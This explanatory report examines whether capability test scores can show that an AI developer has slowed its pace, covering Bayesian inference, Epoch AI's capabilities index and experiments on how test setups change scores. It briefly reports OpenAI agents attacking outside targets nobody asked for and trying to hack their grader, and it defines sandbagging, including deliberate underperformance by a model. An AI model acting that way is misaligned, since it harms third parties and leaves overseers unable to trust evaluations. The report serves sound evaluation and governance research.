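# What capability test scores can show about whether an AI developer has slowed down

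## Why test scores are offered as evidence of restraint

In 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies said that the industry should improve its models more slowly. A company that slows down alone risks losing customers and investors to rivals that don't, and the technology may arrive at about the same time anyway. A developer may therefore be willing to slow down if its rivals do, but it needs a way to tell whether they have. AI companies train their models in private and choose what to publish. They publish results of capability evaluations, which are structured tests that score an AI model's performance on set tasks, and outside groups run such tests too. If a rival's scores stopped rising, or rose more slowly than before, that might be evidence of restraint, but it might also have several other explanations.

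Axios, in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), compared the companies' position to a standard puzzle from game theory. Each of two players does better by racing, whatever the other does, yet both would rather that both held back than that both raced. If they play only once, both race, but if they play repeatedly, both can keep holding back, because each can wait until the other races before racing too. That strategy requires each player to see what the other did last, which outsiders mostly can't do in AI development.

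### What pacing means

Pacing is the usual word for what the companies have in mind, which is to deliberately slow the growth of AI capabilities without halting it. In a July 2026 open letter quoted by Willison (2026), 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies (the ones that build the most capable models) asked the US government to support international work on technical and institutional tools that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier" as AI development becomes automated.

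One of the signers was Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. That September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) made the case for slowing down at length. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because AI systems had begun to help build their successors, a loop known as recursive self-improvement. His second reason was an incident in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents (models that act on their own over many steps) attacked outside targets that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the "grader" that was evaluating them. According to Axios, the agents were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. Amodei argued that if slowing down gave researchers even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, they could use the time to reduce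 the danger greatly.

His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access close to an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei expects this to need government support, since some forms of coordination are legally difficult.
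3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as that is possible, and take seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Amodei wrote that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and that progress "will still seem fast". In his follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he called stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that examined the employees' letter, found the term "pacing" vague. Under the definition it suggests instead, paced automated research might still improve capabilities much faster than they improve today.

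Test scores are therefore harder to interpret as evidence of a slowdown than of a full stop. If the companies had promised to stop, one newly trained model that clearly beat its predecessor would show that its developer had broken the promise. A developer that slows down still produces better models, so its scores keep rising, but less steeply. An outsider has to compare that rise with the one that would have happened without the slowdown, which nobody observes. The rate of improvement before any slowdown is also uncertain. The Institute for Progress notes that Anthropic's own benchmarking suggested its recent Mythos models had set a new, higher trend for capability growth, while independent benchmarking by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speedup as of August 2026.

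The size of the slowdown also matters, and the first concrete offers are small. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes the central offer, which is that for 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, adds that Anthropic is delaying the start of its next model by at least six weeks, and that Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait of 60 to 90 days. Häggström had earlier compared the September plan to a driver near the Grand Canyon in thick fog who slows from 90 km/h to 50 when he ought to stop. After seeing the 14-day figure, Häggström revised the comparison so that the driver slows only to 85 km/h.

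His complaint is about safety, but the difference between speeds of 85 and 90 is also hard to measure. A waiting period doesn't change a model's own score, since a model that sat unused for two weeks answers test questions exactly as well as one that did not. The delay could only show up in the dates and scores of later models.

Rivals have reasons to want stronger evidence of a slowdown than a promise. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had both responded favorably to Amodei's essay. It also pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it, and questioned whether the industry should police itself at all. A slowdown favors whichever company is ahead when it begins. In November, ABC News reported an outside group's claim that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as the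 year before (*Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says*, 2026). Whether or not that figure is accurate, a company can call for restraint while speeding up its own development.

### What recommends scores over other evidence

Test scores are offered as evidence of restraint partly because they measure capabilities, which are what pacing is meant to slow. Counts of chips, staff or spending measure what goes into a model, and a developer with better methods can get more out of the same chips. Scores are also easy to share and compare, and a company can disclose them without revealing how it built its models.

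Test scores are also offered as evidence because they already exist. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that President Trump and executives of six companies signed on September 29, 2026, includes a commitment to monitor models' capabilities during training and deployment (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026).

Other ways to verify restraint are less developed than test scores. The Institute for Progress recommends, among other things, a consortium of government and industry to prototype verification technologies, testbeds for AI hardware, and the construction of one fully verifiable data center, but these are still proposals. Amodei says verifying any pacing commitment depends on evaluators with inside access, who have only begun their work. Rivals can already look up published test scores.

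### How a model gets its score

Developers build a large model in two main stages. In pretraining, they feed a huge amount of text through a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers, and a training procedure gradually changes those numbers until the network predicts well what comes next in the text. (The network's remaining error on unseen text at the end of this stage is its pretraining loss, which some in the industry have proposed as a yardstick for pacing.) In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as programming problems, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the kinds of behavior that scored well more likely. A developer can extend this second stage, or repeat it with new tasks, without redoing pretraining.

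While training a model, a developer saves copies of it, called checkpoints. A single project can produce a great many, but the developer usually releases only one or a few. How capable a company's AI is on a given date therefore depends on which checkpoint one means, and the best one may be unreleased.

To run a capability evaluation, a tester picks a checkpoint and gives it tasks within a test setup, meaning the software, tools, instructions and computing budget that the model has during the test. In a programming test, for instance, the model might get a faulty program, a command line and a fixed amount of computing, and the tester then runs hidden checks to see whether the repair works. Models can behave differently from run to run, so testers often repeat each task several times and report the share of successes. This score depends on both the model and the setup, so the same checkpoint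 may well score higher with better tools or more time.

A few terms recur in disputes over such numbers:

- Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show its best performance, through prompts, tools, computing budget or extra training. When a tester does too little of it, the result falls below what the model can do (under-elicitation), whether or not anyone intended that.
- Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test, which a developer may arrange or a model may choose.
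- Saturation is the state of a test on which the best models score near the maximum, so that it no longer registers gains. On a saturated test, a developer going at full speed and one that has stopped both show a flat line.

There are two main kinds of test. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which testers score many models, usually to rank them. A dangerous-capability evaluation looks for abilities that could cause severe harm, such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks or automated AI research. Its testers care less about ranking models than about whether a model has crossed some threshold. They may have good reason to keep the tasks secret, since a detailed test of weapons knowledge can itself contain hazardous information. The two kinds overlap (a cybersecurity benchmark can serve as both), but a company may well publish a long table of benchmark results and only a few lines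 about dangerous abilities.

There is still little agreement on how to measure those abilities. In June 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a proposed US framework for governing frontier AI, objected that even cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities "lack agreed evaluation methods". Under the framework, a government body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would have developed the methods later with the firms whose models it would be measuring.

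### A signal to stop, or proof of having slowed

People have proposed two different uses for a test score, and they are easily confused. In one, a high score on a dangerous-capability evaluation is the signal for a developer to stop. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) sets out a five-step scheme of this kind.

1. Developers or outside testers evaluate frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
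2. Whenever a model "fails" a set of evaluations, which it does by showing a sufficiently dangerous ability, its developer pauses further training of that model. The developer also pauses work on similar models and their deployment, and publishes no related research.
3. Other developers receive notice of the discovery and pause their own work on similar models.
4. During the pause, the developer contains the model, studies why it failed and puts safety precautions in place.
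5. Developers resume only once they have met certain safety thresholds.

The hard part is setting the line between passing and failing. Alaga and Schuett wanted it very high because a pause is so intrusive, but they also wanted to avoid false negatives, where a model has a dangerous ability but doesn't trigger a pause. They left open how to balance these aims, and how similar a rival's model must be before the rival has to pause too. They described four versions of the scheme: a purely voluntary one that relies on public pressure, a collective agreement, a shared auditor, and a legal requirement. They saw antitrust law as a serious obstacle to developers agreeing among themselves to stop work.

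To verify that a developer has really paused, Alaga and Schuett suggest whistleblower programs and outside bodies with the right to read documents, interview employees and attend meetings. In their scheme, test scores trigger the pause but are not among the suggested ways to verify it.

Test scores are also offered as proof of compliance, where a low or flat score is supposed to assure everyone else that the developer has slowed. This requires a larger inference than using a score as a trigger for stopping. A trigger needs only the fact that the tested model can do something dangerous. Proof of compliance uses a fact about one model to support a claim about a company's conduct over months, but the company might have kept trying to advance and made little progress.

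Using test scores as evidence of restraint also reverses the usual incentive. Normally a company gains from high scores, because customers, investors and potential hires compare them. It therefore has good reason to choose a favorable test setup and spend money on getting the model's best performance, so readers worry that the scores are too high. Once low scores count as proof of compliance, the company gains from them instead, and readers have to consider whether the scores understate what the model can do. The company could lower its scores just by putting less effort into doing well, without rigging a test.

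The trigger scheme already has some of this problem. A developer that fails an evaluation has to stop its training run, at least for a while, and Alaga and Schuett expected that some developers would not run the evaluations at all, because testing takes time and they want to deploy quickly. But the triggers apply only to a limited group of tests for severe dangers, and with a very high threshold they should seldom go off. If ordinary benchmarks become evidence of compliance, developers will constantly face the same temptation on every measure of general progress.

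A company that sells access to a model still wants buyers to think the model is excellent, and it cannot easily show customers one score on a public benchmark and rivals another. This gives some protection against understated scores for released models. But a company has no customers to impress with a model it keeps for its own researchers, and the use of such models to build their successors is what Amodei wants to slow down.

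## What can be inferred about slowing from a score

Passing a capability test shows that a model can do at least what was tested, but failing one sets no upper limit on its ability. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) base their account of capability testing on this difference in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. Nobody has a principled method for telling whether a tester has got the best out of a model, and more training, better tools or a new way of prompting might turn a failure into a success. In their example, one unchanged model went from exploiting 5% of a class of software flaws to exploiting 71% when it was given new tools. Models can also learn from material in the prompt while they work, so one that narrowly fails every component of a dangerous task might still learn enough to complete the whole task.

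The lower bound has limits too. If a model answers 60% of the questions in a standard cybersecurity set, a tester can expect it to answer about 60% of further questions of the same kind, but that estimate doesn't extend to real attacks, which aren't drawn from a standard set. A model that memorized the answers during training can also pass without having the ability. Still, if a rival has promised not to build a model that can do a certain thing, and its model does that thing under fair conditions, the rival would struggle to argue that it kept its promise.

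A developer that offers its scores as proof of slowing is claiming that its best model can do no more than the scores show, and tests are worst at supporting that kind of claim. Barnett and Thiergart allow a partial exception for misuse by outsiders. In that case, testers only have to find everything an attacker could get the model to do, and they can have advantages that attackers lack, such as a version of the model without safety training. Someone checking a rival's restraint has no such advantage. To be sure of missing nothing, the checker would have to be at least as good at getting the model to show its abilities as the company that built it.

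Barnett and Thiergart's *Declare and Justify* (2024) lists what anyone must assume in order to claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Three of the assumptions concern models that already exist, and each has a counterpart in a claim about slowing:

- **Coverage.** The testers have thought of all the ways the model could cause harm. For a slowdown, they have tested every ability in which the developer might be advancing, including skill at AI research.
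- **Valid substitutes.** Testers can't ask a model to carry out a real attack, so they set a substitute task. Failing it means something only if nobody could do the real thing without being able to do the substitute. A model that can get there by another route may fail the substitute and still be dangerous.
- **Adequate elicitation.** The testers have got the model to show what it can do.

For predictions about future models, they add further requirements, including tracking everything that raises capabilities, from computing power to algorithms, and having a forecasting method with a good record. They found no method with such a record. An outsider judging whether a developer has slowed down needs this kind of forecast to estimate the scores the developer would have reached at full speed. The outsider also has to assume that the tested model is the developer's best.

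Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers publish and justify their assumptions, and want outside experts to review the justifications. A company that offers scores as evidence of slowing could do the same, so that its rivals would at least know which assumption to dispute.

### Flat scores and rising scores

A failed test still counts for something, and how much depends on how likely the failure would have been if the ability were there. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, makes this exact. For a rival that may or may not have slowed down, and whose scores have gone flat, it reads:

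P(slowed | flat) = P(flat | slowed) × P(slowed) / [P(flat | slowed) × P(slowed) + P(flat | not slowed) × P(not slowed)]

The expression on the left is the probability that the rival has slowed, given flat scores. Scores are "flat" if they are rising clearly more slowly than before, and "rising" if they are rising as fast as before.

Suppose 100 rivals have promised to slow down and half of them do, so before seeing any scores, an observer should give each one a 50% chance of having slowed. Suppose also that 90% of the developers that slowed have flat scores, as do 10% of those that didn't. Then 50 developers have flat scores, and 45 of them have slowed. Seeing a developer's flat scores should therefore raise the observer's estimate of the chance that it has slowed from 50% to 90%.

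Now suppose that hiding progress is easy, and that a developer at full speed shows flat scores with probability 0.6. The slowed developers still produce 45 flat scores, but those at full speed now produce 30. The rival has slowed in 45 of these 75 cases, so a flat score raises the probability that it has slowed to only 60%.

Deliberate hiding could raise the figure to 0.6, but so could failed research, a saturated test or a late release, even without any deceit. The formula doesn't distinguish between these causes.

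Easy hiding weakens the evidence from a rising score less than the evidence from a flat one. When hiding is hard, 5 slowed developers and 45 full-speed developers show a rise, so seeing a rise lowers the probability that a rival has slowed to 10%. When hiding is easy, 5 slowed developers and 20 full-speed developers show a rise, and the probability falls only to 20%. Easy hiding therefore changes the odds of slowing after a flat score from 9 to 1 in favor to 3 to 2 in favor. After a rising score, the odds change from 9 to 1 against to 4 to 1 against, which is still strong evidence. Flat scores lose more because hiding adds many full-speed developers to the flat group, while slowed developers remain rare in the rising group.

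However, an observer sees fewer rises when hiding is easy. Only 25 of the 100 rivals show one, and 30 of the 50 that broke their promise go unnoticed. If hiding were so good that developers at full speed showed rising scores only one time in ten, as often as slowed ones do, neither a rise nor its absence would be evidence of whether a developer had slowed.

Collecting more flat scores may not help much. A company that holds back its best model on one test will hold it back on the others, and in that case the later flat scores add nothing to the first. Five flat scores would raise the probability of slowing from 50% to 88% if they were independent and each was 1.5 times as likely under slowing as without it. Because scores can share a cause in this way, an observer learns more from a different kind of evidence than from another benchmark.

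A rise can also mislead. Suppose a developer has really slowed, and its engineers spend the quiet months finding better prompts and tools for a model they already had. Its scores go up although it has trained nothing new. Let such false alarms be common, so that a slowed developer shows rising scores with probability 0.3 instead of 0.1. Belief that the rival has slowed then comes out as follows, again from a starting point of 50%:

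| Invented case | After flat scores | After rising scores |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding is hard, false alarms rare | 90% | 10% |
| Hiding is easy, false alarms rare | 60% | 20% |
| Hiding is hard, false alarms common | 88% | 25% |
| Hiding is easy, false alarms common | 54% | 43% |

In the last case, the observer learns almost nothing from either result. A rising score is therefore more informative when false alarms are rare. Testers can make them rarer by rerunning the old model under the new test setup, which shows how much of the gain comes from the setup and how much from the model. This requires the old model to remain available.

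When an old model passes a test because it was given better tools, whether the result is a false alarm depends on what the developer promised. If the developer promised to train new models more slowly, it has kept its word. If it promised to limit what its AI can do, better tools break that promise just as a new model would. Either way, the passed test shows what the system can do with those tools, but not when or how the developer achieved the result.

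### How Epoch's index puts many tests on one scale

Judging pacing requires telling a slower rise in scores from a faster one, not just a rising score from a flat one. Single benchmarks are poor at this because each is sensitive only over a limited range of ability. *A benchmark is a sensor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the tradeoff in writing a test of 1,000 questions. If the questions are all about equally hard, the test detects small differences between models near that level but nothing elsewhere. If their difficulty varies widely, the test covers a wider range of ability but has few questions at any one level, so the results are noisy.

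Epoch AI gets around this by merging 41 benchmarks into one number per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025). Google DeepMind, whose pace the index could be used to check, paid for that work and supplied two of its five authors, but Epoch AI runs the index independently.

The method is close to item response theory, which examiners use to estimate both how able the people taking a test are and how hard its questions are. Ho and colleagues apply it to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. They assume that model *m* will score on benchmark *b*:

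score(*m*, *b*) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

C_m is the model's capability and D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, both on the same scale. The slope α_b measures how sharply the benchmark separates models whose capability is near its difficulty. The logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1 along an S-shaped curve. A model therefore scores close to 0% if its capability is far below the benchmark's difficulty, 50% if the two are equal, and close to 100% if its capability is far above.

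A made-up example shows how this links models that never took the same test. In it, both slopes are 1 and an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 0.

1. An old model scores 50% on the easy benchmark, so its capability is also 0.
2. A middle model scores 88% on the easy benchmark, which on the S-curve corresponds to 2 units above it. Its capability is 2.
3. The middle model also takes a hard benchmark and scores 27%, which corresponds to 1 unit below. The hard benchmark's difficulty must therefore be 3.
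4. A new model takes only the hard benchmark and scores 50%. Its capability is 3, three units above the old model's.

The links don't fit together so neatly with real data. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and a program adjusted all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predicted scores were as close as possible to the real ones. They left out models with results on fewer than four benchmarks, and Epoch AI still uses this minimum. The calculation didn't use dates or computing power, but the capabilities of the best models still rose over time in roughly a straight line.

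The size of a unit on the index is arbitrary. Stretching the scale, or adding the same amount to every model and benchmark, doesn't change any predicted score. Epoch AI therefore fixes two points on the index, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Epoch AI estimated the pace of progress by drawing a line through the scores of the 13 models that set a new high on release between September 2024 and June 2026. The first of these, OpenAI's o1-mini, was an early "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before answering. The line rises by 14 points a year, about 70% of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The rate for models without this kind of reasoning was 6 points a year.

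### How long a halved pace takes to show

Suppose a developer whose models follow the 14-point trend halves its pace. Over six months, its scores would rise by 3.5 points instead of 7, so an outsider would have to detect a gap of 3.5 points.

That gap is small compared with the uncertainty in the index. Epoch AI put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the top model of June 2026, at 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8. The intervals for other leading models of that summer are also roughly three points either way. So after six months the gap is only slightly larger than the margin of error on one model's score, and measuring progress takes at least two scores. Some of the error may cancel when the two models have taken the same tests, but an outsider can't count on that.

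Models' scores also scatter around the trend. Epoch AI publishes a band in which the next record-setting model should fall nine times out of ten. For November 12, 2026, the trend line was at 168.0 and the band ran from 164.5 to 174.1. A developer that was on the trend line in mid-May and then halved its pace would be expected to reach about 164.5 by that date, which is the lower edge of the band. If its models' scores scatter evenly above and below its own slower trend, it has about an even chance of landing in the range Epoch AI would expect of a developer at full speed.

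In its newsletter of November 11, 2026, Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174, five points above the previous high of 169, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. That single release raised the record by more than the whole gap in question. GPT-6 Astra's own score had risen from the 166 reported in Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Epoch AI fits all models together, so a model's score can change as new results come in, even if its own results haven't changed. Anyone who wants to hold a company to a trend should therefore save a copy of the data on the day of the promise.

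Results for a single company are even more uneven than the overall record. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 150.0 in November 2025, and Opus 4.6 scored 155.0 ten weeks later. Opus 4.7 followed after another ten weeks and scored just one point higher, a pace of about 5 points a year. A rival looking only at those last ten weeks might have concluded that Anthropic had cut its pace by almost two thirds. By June, Fable 5 had scored another six and a half points higher. When a company releases only a handful of models a year, it's hard to tell a change of policy from an ordinary lull.

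A slowdown is easier to detect after more time has passed. After a year the gap is 7 points, about twice the distance from the trend line to the lower edge of the band. But a year is as long as the shorter delay that Amodei hoped pacing would produce. At 14 points a year, the six-week delay that Anthropic has promised amounts to only about 1.6 points, too few to detect in these data.

The calculation rests on several simplifications:

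- The slowdown starts on a known day and affects scores at once. In practice a model released this month reflects work from many months before, so the gap opens later.
- The developer releases a new model exactly when the outsider wants to measure it, and that model is its best.
- The developer does nothing to lower its scores.
- The old trend would have continued in a straight line.
- A point means the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale.

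The first three make detection look easier than it is. The fourth could hide a slowdown entirely if AI has begun to speed up its own development, which was Amodei's case for pacing. Suppose automated research would have doubled the pace to 28 points a year, and a developer holds itself to half of that. Its scores keep rising by 14 points a year, as before, so an outsider who compares them with the old trend sees no restraint.

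Ho and colleagues tested how well their method detects a change in pace, in this case a speedup. They simulated steady growth in model capabilities followed by a sudden acceleration, generated benchmark scores for the simulated models, and fitted a line with one bend to the results. They counted the acceleration as detected if the slope after the bend exceeded the slope before it by a large enough factor. With moderate noise and all models speeding up together, they detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months.

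A halving of the pace should take longer to detect than a doubling. Doubling a pace of 14 points a year adds 14 points a year, while halving it removes only 7, so the gap that a doubling opens in three months takes six months to appear. The simulated observer also had a lot of data, in one example 600 models over ten years, which is far more than any one company releases. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half the normal level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long.

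False alarms are a more serious problem. When Ho and colleagues ran the method on simulated data with no acceleration, it still reported one 38% of the time on average, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the conditions. They recommend it for flagging changes that deserve a closer look, and it can't do more than that. Suppose a detector for slowdowns had the same 38% false alarm rate and never missed a real slowdown. If we initially thought there was a 50% chance that a rival had slowed, then by Bayes' rule an alarm would raise that to only 72%.

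The method can also miss a change that later looks obvious. In real data up to late 2025, it found a bend in April 2024, after which progress was 1.95 times as fast as before. Ho and colleagues had set a threshold of 2, so this did not count as an acceleration.

### Whether a rate of progress means anything

All of this assumes that each point on the index represents the same increase in capability. Lewis (2026) denies this in *General capability*. He thinks a higher score is decent evidence that one model is better than another but doesn't establish how much better. If scores only rank models, then saying that progress is "half as fast" has no clear meaning.

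A change of scale can make a slowdown disappear. Suppose a developer's best model scores 150 in January, 157 in July and 160.5 the following January, so its gain halves from 7 points to 3.5. If stretching the top of the scale turns 160.5 into 164 and leaves scores up to 157 unchanged, every model keeps its rank but both gains are 7 points. A company accused of racing, or one anxious to prove its restraint, could argue for whichever scale suited it.

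The S-curve formula sets the spacing on the ECI. With a slope of 1, it counts a rise from 27% to 50% on a benchmark as one unit and a rise from 50% to 88% as two. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%. It fitted the data just as well, accounting for 87% of the variation in scores against 86% for the S-curve, so the data do not show which spacing is right.

Lewis considers the choice of curve a fairly minor problem, since a different curve would change the distances between particular models but not the broad picture. He worries more that the benchmarks change along with the models. People design new tests to separate current models, and some tests separate them more sharply than others. The index corrects for this only by assuming that every benchmark's curve has the same shape, apart from being shifted or stretched. If that's wrong, a new batch of tests can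 change the slope of the trend even if developers carry on as before. Lewis suspects that something like this contributed to the apparent acceleration of 2024, when testers began giving reasoning tests to reasoning models, but he calls his evidence far from conclusive.

Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, so in theory a step from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. It says that a slope of 14 points a year means nothing by itself, but that a change in slope does indicate faster or slower progress.

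Some evidence supports the index. When Ho and colleagues dropped benchmarks at random and refitted the index 100 times, the yearly gain stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 in their original units in 95% of the runs, with a middle value of 0.54. A halved pace would fall well outside that range. The index also agrees fairly well with the time horizon, a different kind of measure that the testing group METR bases on how long tasks take a person and how often a model completes them. When the ECI launched, a gain of about 5 points corresponded to a doubling of the time horizon. Lewis replies that both measures may share the same distortion, which would make their agreement weaker evidence than it seems.

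For judging a slowdown, the builders are more convincing than Lewis about the curve. An outsider compares two neighboring stretches of the scale, say 150 to 157 and 157 to 164, and only a strange curve would make one represent twice as much capability as the other. Lewis himself grants that capability is closer to linear in the ECI than in some absurd rescaling of it. But he is more convincing about the benchmarks, because the set of tests is much more likely to change halfway through the comparison. Testers could avoid this by freezing the set on the day of the promise, but the frozen tests would soon saturate and show a slowdown whether or not there was one.

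Some comparisons need only the order of models. If one developer slows down and its rivals don't, its models will start to score below rival models they would once have beaten, and it will take longer to catch up with a given rival model. On Epoch AI's figures, the Chinese company Moonshot first passed OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with Kimi K3, a little over four months after GPT-5.4 was released. The margin was less than a point, so even the order is uncertain. The meaning of a delay in months doesn't depend on how the scale is spaced, but the delay measures only relative speed. If all the leading companies slow down together, as they say they want to, the order and the delays may stay the same.

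A single score can also hide where progress is happening. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 170 on the mathematics version of the index but only 164 on the software version, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. A developer could let its general score level off while its models improved quickly at helping to build their successors, the ability that matters most for pacing. High scores also don't guarantee useful work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

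*AI benchmarking has a y axis problem*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends tracking important milestones instead of combining them into one number. To pace development, companies could agree on tasks, such as carrying out a research project unaided, that no model should be able to do before a certain date. They would then not have to argue about how much a point on a score is worth. If a model did one of the tasks early, everyone would know that its developer had exceeded the agreed limit. If no model did, the companies would still need to know how hard the testers had tried to get the models to succeed.

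## Experiments on how much the tester's effort changes the score

In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on the ARC-AGI-3 test under one setup and 70.3% under another. The test consists of small puzzle games without instructions. A model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing, and it scores higher the fewer moves it needs compared with human players. ARC Prize, which runs the test, gives only the higher score in the public table in its *Results*. Faisal (2026) pointed out in *ARC Prize 2026* that the model needed a special setup to reach that score.

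ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* has fuller figures for the model's predecessor, which came out in September. In the standard setup, every company's model gets the same plain interface and has to write itself notes about anything it wants to remember. The adapted setup turns on two features that OpenAI designed for its own models. One keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next, and the other condenses a long history so that the model can go on using it. ARC Prize ran both setups at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model works through before it acts:

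| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapted score | Standard cost | Adapted cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

One model's score ranged from 17.5% to 99.9%, depending on the setup and how much reasoning it used. It scored far higher with the adapted setup and no reasoning than with the standard setup and maximum reasoning. The adapted setup also cost less at every reasoning level.

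OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had identified the likely reason in July. The official software discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the history grew too long, so an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had to keep working the game out again. Enabling the two settings raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut the text it produced to a sixth. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it leaves out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. Starting with GPT-6 Astra, it published results both with and without them.

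The choice of setup also changes how fast OpenAI appears to be progressing. Between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, the adapted score went from 99.9% to 100%, which looks like a standstill because the test had saturated, while the standard score rose by almost 8 points. Comparing scores from different setups exaggerates progress. ARC Prize's results table lists GPT-5.6 at 7.8% in July and GPT-6 at 99.95% in September, a rise of 92 points, compared with 55 points in the standard setup.

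### Prompts, tools and agent software

Agent software runs a model in a loop, passing it the task, carrying out its commands and returning the results. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three such programs on five models, using 139 questions from a test of general-assistant work such as browsing the web and reading files. One program simply had the model alternate between acting and looking at the result. Another divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater, and the third had the model write a full plan before acting.

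On the harder questions, the choice of program changed Claude Opus 4.7's score by as much as 28 percentage points, while GPT-5.5's score changed by only 6. Among Anthropic's models, the strongest one gained the most from the more structured programs on these questions. Before collecting any data, Starace had predicted the opposite, that stronger models would depend less on the program.

The 28-point gap leaves out the many Opus runs that a software fault spoiled, and it shrinks to 14 points if those runs are counted as failures. The simple loop also had a different web tool from the other two programs, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the program. Still, Starace cites a similar difference from Pimpale and colleagues (2025), in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on a set of programming problems with a low-effort setup and 62.2% with a high-effort one.

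Giving a model tools can change its score more than changing the program around it. On *Proof of Time* (2026), a benchmark about judging scientific ideas, accuracy on one group of questions rose from near zero to about two thirds when the models could use tools.

More sophisticated software doesn't always help, though. METR (2026) found that two commercial coding programs, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, did not outperform its own generic software on its time horizon tests. When METR repeatedly resampled the results, Claude Code beat the generic software with Claude Opus 4.5 in 50.7% of the samples, about what chance would give, and Codex beat it with GPT-5 in only 14.5%. METR suggests that the commercial programs suit work where a person checks in often, whereas its tests run unattended. For example, GPT-5 in Codex sometimes finished by offering further help, even though no user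 was present.

That result is also evidence about prompts, whose effect is hard to assess separately because testers tend to change them along with the software. The commercial programs give the model far more elaborate instructions than METR's programs do, and the extra instructions produced no measurable gain.

Some software raises a model's score mainly by working faster. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran OpenAI's models on Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher with Codex than with a generic program. When they allowed up to 32 times as long for each task, most of the gap disappeared, and for the smaller GPT-5.4 mini it shrank from 30 points to 5. Under the normal limits, more than half of all failed attempts ran out of time.

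A tester can also lose points by failing to check the test for faults. Buchanan and colleagues found faults in 28 of the 89 tasks, and some of these tasks rejected valid solutions. Fixing the faults changed individual scores by up to 12 points. METR had a smaller problem of the same kind, as its scoring code rejected some correct answers because of stray spaces or line breaks.

### Attempts and computing budget

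If a model has a probability *p* of completing a task on any one attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. For example, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, reports in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that a version of Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated cyberattack in 3 of 10 attempts, when no model had completed it before. If its true success rate is 30%, a tester would have a 70% chance of seeing it fail in a single attempt, but only a 3% chance of seeing it fail in all of ten attempts. From the same ten runs, a tester could also report either a 30% success rate or simply that the model can do the task.

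Repeated attempts are useful outside the test only if someone can identify a successful one. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) found that extra attempts were more likely to include a correct answer, but that models often couldn't select it. An attacker doesn't have this problem when trying an exploit shows whether it works. A company using AI to speed up its own research also avoids it if it can run the resulting code and see whether it works.

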